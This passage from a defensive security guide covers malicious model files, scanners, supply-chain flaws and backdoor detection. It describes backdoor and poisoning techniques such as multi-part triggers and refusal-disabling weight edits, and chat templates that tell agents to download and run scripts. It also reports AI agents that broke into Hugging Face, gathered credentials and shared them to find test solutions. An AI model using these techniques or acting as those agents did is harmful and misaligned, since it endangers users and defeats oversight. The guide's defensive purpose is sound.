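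Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Earlier studies had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two. PickleBall blocked all 84. It loaded 201 of the harmless models, or 79.8%, and they gave the same results as under ordinary loading. The weights-only loader loaded 157. Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall failed to load, 44 were YOLO models, mainly because their files refer to the same code under inconsistent names. A policy took a median of 14 seconds to generate, and loading took a median of 1.75% longer.

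PickleBall requires some manual work from its operator. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before the tool could analyse them properly. It also assumes that the library is trustworthy, and it does not check the weights or any hidden behaviour in them. An attacker might be able to build something harmful from permitted functions alone. The researchers know of no such attack on a model but do not rule one out.

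The remaining approach is to load the file in a sandbox and watch what it does to the machine. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this called RE-MOAT, which they describe in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*. RE-MOAT records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Models loaded in the same framework behave much alike, so the list of expected actions has only 27 entries for PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow together. The researchers derived the list from 600 models of their own and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. RE-MOAT reports any other action as suspicious, such as a network connection while a local file is loading.

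RE-MOAT ignores how an attack is written, so it can catch attacks that nobody has described yet. In one experiment, it detected all 31 demonstration attacks without a specific rule for any of them. The researchers then collected 88,789 files from Hugging Face and excluded about 12% that needed software that was not installed. RE-MOAT flagged 23 of the remaining 77,974 files, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious, so there were no false alarms. The miss rate is unknown because the researchers did not inspect the files that RE-MOAT passed.

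RE-MOAT has no defence against a file designed to behave well under observation, although its makers know of no model that does this.

### An LLM as the judge

Qin and colleagues tried to supply the context missing from function lists without running the file. Their scanner, DITTO, takes over from the normal loading software once it locates the pickle, before anything dangerous can happen. It works through the instructions, recording each sensitive call as a symbol instead of making it, then discards the routine steps, which cuts the average record from 2,995 to 404. A language model then checks whether the remaining steps merely rebuild a model or do something else.

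In a test on 92 malicious and 959 harmless files, DITTO detected every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. It took 4.2 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 for older scanners, but the difference hardly matters to a reviewer with a few files.

DITTO's weak point is its language model. When Qin and colleagues replaced the default, a DeepSeek model, with the small GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. Three runs with the default model produced 20 false alarms. In seven of these, the model's written reasoning identified nothing wrong, but its verdict was still "likely malicious". An attacker also writes part of the model's input, and Qin and colleagues accept that a sophisticated attempt to mislead the model might succeed. A reviewer who uses DITTO should name the language model in the report and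 read the recorded steps as well as the verdict.

### Why the published error rates differ

Each pair of figures below gives the share of harmless files the tool wrongly rejected, then the share of malicious files it missed. A dash means the researchers did not test that tool.

| Tool | Basis for the decision | PickleBall's test (252 harmless, 84 malicious) | DITTO's test (959 harmless, 92 malicious) | RE-MOAT's test, earlier labels (254 harmless, 80 malicious) | RE-MOAT's test, new labels (275 harmless, 59 malicious) |
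|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 6.3% / 10.7% | 4.9% / 8.4% | 6.3% / 8.8% | 12.7% / 8.5% |
| PickleScan | Forbidden and allowed functions | – | 28.7% / 0% | – | – |
| ModelTracer | Forbidden actions during loading | 0% / 47.6% | – | 0.4% / 47.5% | 0.4% / 28.8% |
| Fickling | Allowed functions | – | 99.5% / 1.2% | 37.8% / 0% | 42.5% / 0% |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | Allowed functions | 37.7% / 0% | – | 37.8% / 0% | 42.5% / 0% |
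| PickleBall | Policy derived from the library | 20.2% / 0% | – | 20.5% / 0% | 26.5% / 0% |
| DITTO | Language model's judgement | – | 0.7% / 0% | – | – |
| RE-MOAT | Expected actions during loading | – | – | 0% / 26.2% | 0% / 0% |

Ranking the tools across columns would be misleading. Fickling, a pickle analyser from Trail of Bits, rejected 99.5% of the harmless files in DITTO's test and about 40% in RE-MOAT's, but the two tests used different mixes of files and the researchers probably ran Fickling in different modes. Even within one column, a scanner's false alarm is a warning that someone can look into, while a loader's stops the model from loading. The weights-only loader also rejects some harmless files by design, because it is meant to load only weights and some of these files contain whole models.

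The malicious files, however, are nearly the same in every column. Qin and colleagues took 336 of their 1,051 files from PickleBall's collection, and by subtraction these include 83 of their 92 malicious ones. RE-MOAT's comparison also used that collection. Three studies that each report no misses are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. PickleBall, DITTO and RE-MOAT also each came out best in a test run by their own developers.

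RE-MOAT's score depends heavily on the definition of "malicious", as its two columns show. Digregorio and colleagues moved 21 files from the malicious group to the harmless one, and 18 of these do nothing worse than print a message. RE-MOAT has a perfect score with the new labels but misses 26.2% of malicious files with the earlier ones. The relabelling is reasonable if the aim is to find files that damage a computer. But a reviewer has to say whether a file is safe to load, so a file that runs its author's code belongs in the report even if that code only prints a greeting.

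Qin and colleagues calculated each scanner's error rates only from the files it could read, and the three older scanners could not read seven of the malicious ones. PickleScan's miss rate would rise from 0% to 7.6% if those seven counted as misses. ModelScan failed to read about a fifth of the collection. A report should therefore list the files that a scanner could not open separately from the ones it passed.

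Researchers have repeatedly made malicious files that existing scanners accept, so a clean scan cannot prove a file harmless.

### Five models that worked through the chat template

On 26 November 2026 malspark, a security-research site, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), which summarizes malspark's findings, reports that the scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. It found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the following day. Antivirus software and pickle scanners had not flagged the files.

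One account offered two "uncensored" models, versions with their refusals removed. Someone had attached a Windows program to the end of each file, after the last tensor, in a part that software for running models never reads. The templates were clean until 26 November, when the account changed them so that the model would begin every answer with a command. Pasting the command into the Windows command line would extract and start the hidden program, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures through the webcam.

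The other account published three models aimed at AI agents, programs that let a model act on a computer by itself. If the user's message contained a certain common phrase, the template added a false system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. Malspark could not recover the script, so what it would have done is unknown.

Loading or chatting with any of the five models was harmless, as the Russian-language report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) points out for the first two. Someone had to run the command, or give an agent permission to run commands. There were 2,428 downloads, which the headline of malspark's own post describes as more than 2,400 "victims", but no report gives the number of infected computers. People who downloaded the first account's models before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that would prompt them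 to start it.

Reports differ on whether Hugging Face removed the models because they describe different days. ThreatRoundup, writing on 2 December, repeats malspark's statement that all five were online on 27 November. In *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, 黃, a reporter for the Hong Kong site HK01, says that Hugging Face had taken all five down by 29 November, when downloads stood at 2,807.

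The pickle defences would not have helped here, because the file contained no pickle. A sandbox would have recorded nothing unusual during loading. Two checks from the static-inspection stage would have worked: comparing the file's length with the sizes it declares, and comparing its template with the original developer's. Malspark released a free tool, gguf-radar, that looks for attached data and suspicious templates and can write a clean copy with the same weights. ThreatRoundup also suggests giving the server a reviewed template, so that the server ignores the one in the file.

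Switching to safetensors would solve only part of the problem. 黃 reports a warning from the firm Spectrum Security that safetensors does not allow attached data, but models in that format still depend on a separate template, which an attacker can alter in the same way. The attack also came four days after the upload. If Tarnbrook had commissioned a review of one of these models on 24 November and downloaded the file again on the 27th, the reviewer would have approved a different template from the one on Tarnbrook's server.

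### False alarms when malware is rare

Suppose a scanner raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless repositories, and malspark's five were the only malicious ones among 3,273,389. The scanner would produce about 3,270 false alarms. Even if it caught all five malicious repositories, only about one alarm in 650 would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, an analyst would spend about 545 hours checking the false ones.

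This is an illustration, not an estimate, because malspark found five but the true number is unknown. Its scan looked for a particular kind of attack in GGUF files. In a much smaller sample, RE-MOAT alone had flagged 23 malicious files in other formats.

The RE-MOAT sample gives a slightly more realistic calculation. If 23 of 77,974 files are malicious and a scanner has DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7%, it will flag the 23 malicious files and about 546 harmless ones, so roughly 4% of its alarms will be correct. RE-MOAT itself raised no false alarms on those files, but at the 95% confidence level its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in 26,000, which would mean up to 126 false alarms across 3.27 million repositories.

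A hub has to keep false alarms extremely rare, or its users will learn to ignore the warnings. Tarnbrook's reviewer has one adapter, one base model and a handful of other files to check, and can investigate every alarm by hand. It therefore makes sense to run several tools that work in different ways and accept some false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

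## Which surrounding software and services does a review have to include?

A machine can be compromised even if the model file on it passes every check for malicious code. Other programs download the file, merge it with an adapter, convert it, load it and serve the model's answers, and a flaw in any of them can give an attacker the same access as a malicious file would. Some outside services can also replace the file, or the software that reads it, before either reaches the customer.

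### The components of one deployment

Tarnbrook's assistant runs on a single GGUF file, but that file depends on at least six other components.

| Component | What the tester checks | Who could replace an artifact there |
|---|---|---|
| Hub repositories of the base model and adapter | Whether downloads name an exact revision; whether saved hashes still match | The publisher, anyone with the publisher's write token, anyone with control of the hub |
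| Engineer's computer, used for the merge | Versions of Python, PyTorch and the adapter library; saved tokens and cloud keys | The engineer, and any package that ran there |
| Conversion service | What the operator discloses about isolation and software versions; its permissions on Tarnbrook's hub account | The operator, or an intruder in the service |
| Model storage | Which accounts can write; whether a log records changes | Anyone with write permission |
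| Inference server, the program that runs the model | Exact version; the account it runs under; open ports; outbound connections | Whoever installs or updates it |
| Package registry or internal mirror | Pinned versions and hashes; who administers the mirror | Package maintainers and mirror administrators |

Pinning means fixing the exact version of a component so that reinstalling it yields the same bytes. Pinning a model requires the full revision identifier from the hub, because a branch name such as "main" refers to whatever the publisher uploaded last. Pinning Python packages requires a lock file that lists every package with its hash, including indirect dependencies.

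The tester looks up known vulnerabilities for the software versions actually running, because servers often run from container images that include their own copies of each library.

The server program only needs read access to the model. If its account can also write to the model folder, an attacker who breaks into the server can alter the model, and the change will survive a restart and a software update. The tester can check for this by using that account to try to create an empty file in the folder.

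A similarly simple test of network access is to start the server with outbound traffic blocked. If the server fails to load the model, some component probably fetches something from outside at each start, and the reviewer has to add that source to the inventory.

Stored credentials are harder to find. The hosted converter published its output under the user's own hub account, so it needed write access to that account. If Tarnbrook never revoked that access, anyone who breaks into the service may be able to replace the company's models. Attackers do look for such credentials. In September 2025, they altered the automated workflows of many software projects to steal the tokens used to publish packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. With a working token, a thief could have released a new version of a package under its real name. PyPI (2025) invalidated the affected tokens and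 saw no sign that the thieves had used them on the registry.

Tarnbrook cannot authorise a test of the conversion service, which routinely opens files from strangers. Trail of Bits found that the safetensors project's conversion script could run code from the file it was converting. Such services may get little attention from security teams. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says teams treat the infrastructure that ingests and transforms data as plumbing. He was discussing dataset processing, but a model converter does much the same job.

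The reviewer can still check the service's output. If the engineer kept the adapter, the reviewer can merge it into the base model again, convert the result in-house with the same tool and settings, and compare the two files tensor by tensor. A match would clear the service for that file without anyone having to inspect the service. Rounding or a different tool version may explain small differences, but would not explain a changed chat template or an extra block of data.

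### The Diffusers flaws

Diffusers is Hugging Face's Python library for running models that generate images, video and audio. According to The Hacker News, people downloaded it more than 8.1 million times in July 2026. It has the same `trust_remote_code` option as Transformers, but in 2026 researchers disclosed several ways a repository's Python code could run even with the option off.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces all of them to the order of events during loading. The library first ran a download step, which read the model's configuration to determine whether the repository used custom code, and stopped if it did and the user had not allowed it. A second step then read the configuration again from the downloaded files and ran any custom code it found. The second step did not check for permission, so it ran code that the first step had not seen even if the user had not allowed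 it.

The two steps could give different results for several reasons. They used different rules to recognise custom code. This flaw has the public identifier CVE-2026-44827 and a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The download step also fetched the configuration and the remaining files in separate requests, so the repository could change in between. This is CVE-2026-45804, which scores 7.5 because an attacker would need good timing. The GitHub user Vancir reported three more variants, which share the identifier CVE-2026-44513 and a score of 8.8. In these, the check either examined the wrong repository or never ran.

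One of Vancir's variants particularly affects organisations that take the precaution of downloading a model once and always loading it from their own disk. In the affected versions, loading from a local folder skipped the download step and therefore the check, so custom code in that folder could run even with the option off. These organisations were protected only if someone had searched the copy for Python files.

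All versions before 0.38.0 are affected. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists them one by one from 0.0.1 to 0.37.1. The dates vary somewhat between sources:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March | Zaban and Shani report the first two flaws to Hugging Face |
| 30 April | Hugging Face releases version 0.38.0, according to Zaban and Shani; Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives 1 May |
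| 7 May | The advisory for CVE-2026-44513 appears |
| 14 May | CVE-2026-44827 appears |
| 20 May | CVE-2026-45804 appears, according to Zaban and Shani |
| 13 July | The Python advisory database lists the same flaw, the date in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) |
| 15 July | The CVE record for it appears, the date in OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) |
| 27 July | Zaban and Shani publish their full account |

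Hugging Face fixed the flaws by moving the check into the function that all custom code passes through, whether from the hub or a local folder. For users who could not upgrade at once, the maintainers suggested searching local copies for unexpected Python files and reading any custom code from a second repository. They describe these steps as mitigations and the upgrade as the only complete fix.

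A program should check code at the point where it runs it, and should check the same bytes it is about to run. Similarly, a reviewer's approval does not cover newer versions of the files that the server fetches after the review.

Zaban and Shani found a similar problem in Transformers, which Tarnbrook is more likely to use because its model generates text. If a user has allowed custom code, some loading routes fetch its newest version even when the configuration came from an earlier revision. The library prints a warning but still runs the code. Hugging Face acknowledged the report, but Zaban and Shani don't name a version that fixes the problem. Transformers has a separate revision setting for code, so a reviewer should check that the customer has pinned both the model and the code.

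A reviewer can also test a customer's loading software directly. The reviewer sets up a private test repository whose custom code only writes a line to a log, loads it with the option off by every route the production system uses, and checks the log for the line. This test would have exposed at least the local-folder flaw, even if the reviewer knew nothing about how Diffusers works internally.

### A loader, a package and a server

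In April 2025 the PyTorch project disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a specially made file run code even when loaded in weights-only mode. It affects versions up to 2.5.1 and is fixed in 2.6.0. Before the disclosure, many security guides recommended this mode as the safe way to open an untrusted pickle. A note that someone "loaded the file in weights-only mode" is therefore incomplete without the PyTorch version. If Tarnbrook's engineer merged the adapter with PyTorch 2.5 and the adapter was a pickle file, the setting does not prove that the computer stayed clean. A perfect score against known malicious files, like the loader's in the test by Kellas and colleagues, does not rule out this kind of flaw either.

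Attackers can also take over a package that has no flaw. LiteLLM is a Python package that gives applications a common interface to many companies' models. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious releases on PyPI, versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which stole credentials from the machines that ran them. With the second release, the malicious code ran every time Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. The maintainers traced the compromise to a security scanner in their build process. PyPI blocked the releases within hours, but anyone who had installed one of them had to treat every credential on the machine as stolen.

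Users of Diffusers needed to upgrade quickly, while users of LiteLLM were safer if they had stayed on an old version. Pinning versions helps in both cases, provided that someone regularly reviews the pins. The customer then upgrades when an advisory gives a reason to, and otherwise waits a few days before adopting a new release. A tester should ask when anyone last changed the pins, since a lock file from early 2025 may pin versions with many known flaws.

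The inference server vLLM had a flaw, CVE-2025-66448, much like the one in Diffusers. In versions before 0.11.1, one of its configuration classes could fetch and run Python code from a repository named in the model's configuration, even with `trust_remote_code` off. The flaw became public in late 2025. Since vLLM and Diffusers are separate projects, the mistake is probably easy to make wherever a library checks for custom code in one function and loads it in another.

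The application framework also belongs in the review. Zaban and Shani cite their firm's earlier findings on Chainlit and Dify, two popular tools for building AI applications. Two critical flaws in Chainlit exposed cloud keys, and the flaws in Dify let attackers read other customers' AI data. Tarnbrook's assistant can look up orders and draft refunds, so some part of the system holds credentials for the order database. If the credentials are on the same machine as the model server, a flaw in the server may expose them. Moving them to a separate service with narrow permissions would limit the damage from any flaw described in this section.

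### The hub as a dependency

A customer who downloads from a hub also relies on the hub's security. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. The company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that run on the hub), and had verified that its container images and published packages were clean.

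*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of its technical timeline, which puts the intrusion between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content that the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests they were trying to pass. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI and two independent research firms each published findings on 26 August. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, obtained production credentials and downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of servers.

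The agents therefore reached systems from which an attacker might have tampered with software that customers download. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the agents had write access to Hugging Face's source code, but that the company's review found no unauthorised changes to code, branches or automated workflows. The published packages and container images matched their expected hashes. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against reading too much into such findings, since finding no unauthorised package does not mean there was no write access.

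The evidence is stronger for the packages than for the models. A matching digest shows that a package file is unchanged, as long as the intruders could not also change the reference digest. Hugging Face concludes in its summary that the intrusion did not affect the models, but does not describe how it checked.

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings of its investigation, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour, but none of this work was an audit of the models stored on the hub. Hugging Face brought in its own forensic specialists, but noze, writing after the July timeline, still listed independent forensic confirmation as an open question.

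Probably no public model changed. The agents were apparently looking for test solutions, and the two companies' accounts, based partly on separate logs, do not contradict each other on this point. But the main evidence that the models did not change is Hugging Face's own statement.

Customers can reduce that reliance for the files they use. If Tarnbrook recorded a hash of the base model before 9 July, it can compare it with the hash of the file now on the hub, and a match means the intrusion did not change the file. Without an earlier hash, the reviewer can look for an independent copy, perhaps on another hub or at a company that downloaded the same revision in the spring, but an obscure adapter may not have one.

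A check of the hub's own systems also cannot detect an attacker who logs in as a publisher. OpenAI reports that one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and shared the credentials with other agents. Neither company reports that the agents used the credentials to alter a model. Such a change would have looked like an ordinary upload by the account's owner. Hugging Face advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, and a reviewer should ask whether Tarnbrook did so.

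Some companies put an internal mirror between their servers and the public registries so that staff can install only approved packages. A review then has to include the mirror, because someone with administrator access to it could potentially replace a package for every machine that installs from it. OpenAI used a mirror in its test environment, and before the intrusion its agents had gained administrator access to it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

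### What package inventories find, and what they miss

Matching a package inventory against a vulnerability database is quick and reliable for what it covers. If version 0.37.1 of Diffusers is on a server, a scanner can report all the flaws above within seconds, without anyone having to understand how they work. The reviewer can repeat the match every day at almost no cost, which is impossible with manual testing.

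A scan's result depends on its date and the database used. No public database could have flagged the Diffusers flaws on 20 March, the day after Zaban and Shani reported them. The Python advisory database added an entry for the race between the two requests more than ten weeks after the fix came out. The delay did little harm, because anyone who had upgraded in response to the first advisory on 7 May was already protected. A report should still give the date of each scan and the database used.

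Some flaws have no fix, so the newest version of a product is as vulnerable as the old ones. In November 2025 the Zero Day Initiative (2025), a programme that reports vulnerabilities to software makers, told a vendor that its product could run code from a malicious checkpoint, a saved copy of a model. Three days later the vendor closed the report and said it would make no changes. The only mitigation the Zero Day Initiative could offer was to restrict the product's use.

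An inventory can also list vulnerable packages that nothing uses. If Diffusers came with Tarnbrook's container image but no program there uses it, the flaws pose little risk to the support assistant. The tester has to find out whether the server can reach the vulnerable code, and may still recommend removing the unused package.

The larger gap concerns model files that determine which code runs. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security firm JFrog discovered in November 2026. A new account published a supposed fine-tuned Llama model whose configuration pointed the loading software to Python files in the same repository. If someone loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` on, these files stole their credentials before the software read any weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories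 the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

Such a download would not have changed a package inventory. The installed version of Transformers would have been the same, perhaps with no known flaw, and the library would have worked as configured. The malicious code arrived as part of a model, which most package scanners do not treat as software. Chat templates and server launch options can also change a system's behaviour without changing its package list. An AI bill of materials can list model files alongside packages, but someone still has to open the files to learn what they make the software do.

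The reviewer can fill much of this gap by observing the running system. Python records which modules a program has loaded and, for most of them, the file each came from. After a Python-based server has loaded the model and answered a few questions, the reviewer exports this record and compares it with the package inventory. A module that came from the model folder or the hub's download cache is code that the inventory missed. The record covers only the modules loaded during that session, so the reviewer should repeat the comparison with each model and adapter that Tarnbrook uses. If the server is a compiled program, as many GGUF servers are, it has no such record, so the reviewer has to compare the program's hash with that of the official release or build the program from source.

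## Can a reviewer find a backdoor hidden in model weights?

A reviewer can sometimes find a backdoor hidden in model weights. Researchers have built tools that find backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed response, and those tools caught most of the examples their makers tried. The tools have much less information to use when the trigger is a topic or a situation, and no published method can show that a model has no backdoor. A reviewer can learn which code runs on the server by checking the file format and the surrounding software, but those checks don't detect backdoors in the weights.

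### Why nobody can read weights like source code

If ordinary software treats one user name differently, its code contains that name, or an encoded form of it, next to an instruction that compares it with the input. A model has no such line because it computes each answer by combining the input with billions of weights, each of which contributes to many unrelated answers. A learned condition can be a slight adjustment to a great many of those weights.

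Knowing where the change is doesn't help a reviewer much either. The blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct whose first layer was slightly modified so that the model adds a particular string to the code it writes. The blogger plotted the difference between a normal and a backdoored model to show how little a person can learn from looking at the plot.

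A model with a backdoor can still score well on benchmarks, because a benchmark is a fixed set of questions that almost never contain the trigger. Attackers also usually train on ordinary examples with ordinary answers alongside the triggered ones, so that the model keeps its skills and its scores barely change.

### What 10,000 clean answers show

If a trigger occurs in one test prompt in a million, a reviewer who runs 10,000 independent prompts has about a 1% chance of hitting it at least once (1 − 0.999999^10,000). Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million prompts.

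A clean run still supports a calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 tests is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The reviewer can thus say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 0.03%. (A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of tests.)

This bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. An attacker who knows the trigger can send it every time, so the model may fail on 100% of the attacker's prompts while the 0.03% figure remains correct for everyone else.

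Attackers can also make it less likely that a tester will set off a backdoor by accident. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several triggers at once. If three unrelated words each occur in one prompt in a thousand, all three occur together in one prompt in a billion. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes other designs that spread the parts of the trigger across a conversation, so a tester who sends only single questions would never send the full trigger.

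Reviewers do better if they choose prompts to test a specific suspicion. For example, they can send the same request twice and change one detail, such as the customer's country. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write vulnerable code when the prompt mentioned a US defence contractor. A general coding benchmark would not have revealed this difference. The difference alone does not show that anyone planted it, since a model can pick up such associations from its training data.

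### How small a change can be

In October 2026 the security firm ProjectDiscovery published *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, a demonstration that resembles Tarnbrook's situation. The firm trained a small adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, merged it into the base model and connected the result to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In all 50 tests where the prompt contained the trigger, the model issued a command to download and run an outside script, which could steal the project's credentials. It took the correct ordinary action in all 50 tests without the trigger. Training this version cost about $8.

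The firm ran this test itself, and 50 clean results are compatible with an accidental activation rate of up to about 6%. More important for a reviewer, the script was not in the model. The weights contained only its address, and whoever controls that address can change the script after the review, so even a perfect reading of the weights would not have revealed the eventual damage. Blocking the agent from contacting unknown addresses would have stopped the download even if nobody had found the backdoor.

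The altered part of a model can be tiny. Some recent models store part of what they have learned in large lookup tables, and a small group of weights controls how the retrieved values enter the rest of the computation. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only that group in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, changing 32.8 million of the model's 176 billion parameters (0.019%). They aimed to switch off the model's refusals whenever a meaningless string appeared. They trained a separate altered copy for each of two standard collections of harmful requests, which were worded to get past refusals, and counted how many requests the model fulfilled.

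| Model and prompt | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the altered model fulfilled one of the 115 HarmBench requests and the original fulfilled two, so the altered model would have scored slightly better on a safety benchmark. On 100 harmless factual questions, the altered copy trained for AdvBench got 84 right and the original got 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

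An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without access to the weights. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added poisoned documents to the training text. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

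The 250-document result has clear limits. The main backdoor only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is simpler to teach than stealing data or writing insecure code. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and an attacker would still have to get the documents into a developer's training set. Even so, a reviewer may have very little to find. In a training set of 250 million documents, 250 are one in a million, and someone who reads 10,000 at random again has about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

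### Searching for the trigger

The US government's research programme on this problem, TrojAI, started in 2020 under IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence services. Research teams built detectors that examine a model after training, for users who cannot see the training data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted a public leaderboard, and evaluators tested the detectors on models withheld from the teams. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main strategies.

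One method, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the reviewer has reference models for comparison. On large models, the backdoor's effect on the statistics is too small to notice.

The other is trigger inversion, which works backwards from the behaviour to the input. For an image classifier with ten categories, the detector picks one category and searches for a small patch that makes the classifier assign many different pictures to it, then repeats this for the other nine. If one category needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the patch may be a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, though it needs far more computing power.

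This search is much harder in language models. They have no short list of categories to try, and a trigger consists of separate tokens, which a search cannot adjust gradually as it can the colours in a picture. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10²² possible five-token triggers. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. They also found that models develop "natural" trojans, exploitable shortcuts that nobody planted, such as associating cows with grass. Finding a trigger therefore reveals a weakness but does not prove that someone planted it.

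Less than two weeks after that report, a team at Microsoft published a way to narrow the search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. It works in four steps.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond with text from their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
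2. It collects character strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures three effects. With a real trigger, the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and it departs from its usual answer.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set threshold.

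Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of these, the trigger produced one fixed sentence. The scanner detected 36 of the 41, and in the same test it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner detected five. In one of those five, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the original.

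These results are encouraging, but the test set was narrow. The researchers made 45 of the 47 models themselves, and the 41 models in the larger group all had essentially the same backdoor. Thirteen clean models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and it could be as high as about 20% at the 95% confidence level. The search doesn't require knowing the trigger or the harm, but the last step does require a way to measure a change in behaviour. The researchers used text similarity for the fixed sentence and a code-analysis tool for insecure code. A reviewer looking for improper refunds at Tarnbrook would have to build a measure for them.

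A scanner may not need to recover the whole trigger to find a backdoor. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative words could activate the backdoors it examined. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model further to ignore inexact triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner may miss some other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that a developer inserts to identify its own model, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

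An outside test raises doubts about the first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one output was related to that trigger, and even that one would not have activated the backdoor. This suggests that the memorised material may be hard to extract when the trigger is a subject rather than a string. However, the test used a single sampling setting and stopped each output after 30 tokens, so it was not a full run of Microsoft's scanner.

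*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security firm AISLE's account of its own experiments, describes backdoors in five models. These backdoors respond to the meaning of the context, so there is no fixed string to search for. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, tried to recover such triggers from models when they already knew the harmful action. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains the poisoned model to state its own triggers. A reviewer could do this only on a spare copy, since the training changes the weights.

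### Reading the model's internal activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input. Unlike the weights, they change from prompt to prompt, so they may show that a backdoor is active even when the answer looks harmless.

The simplest detector is a linear probe. A researcher runs two groups of prompts through the model, records the activations at one layer and fits a formula that separates the groups. The formula then scores each new prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments in which probes reached an AUROC above 99% on models with planted backdoors. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Researchers trained some of the probes only on generic pairs of contrasting statements, with no examples of the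 trigger.

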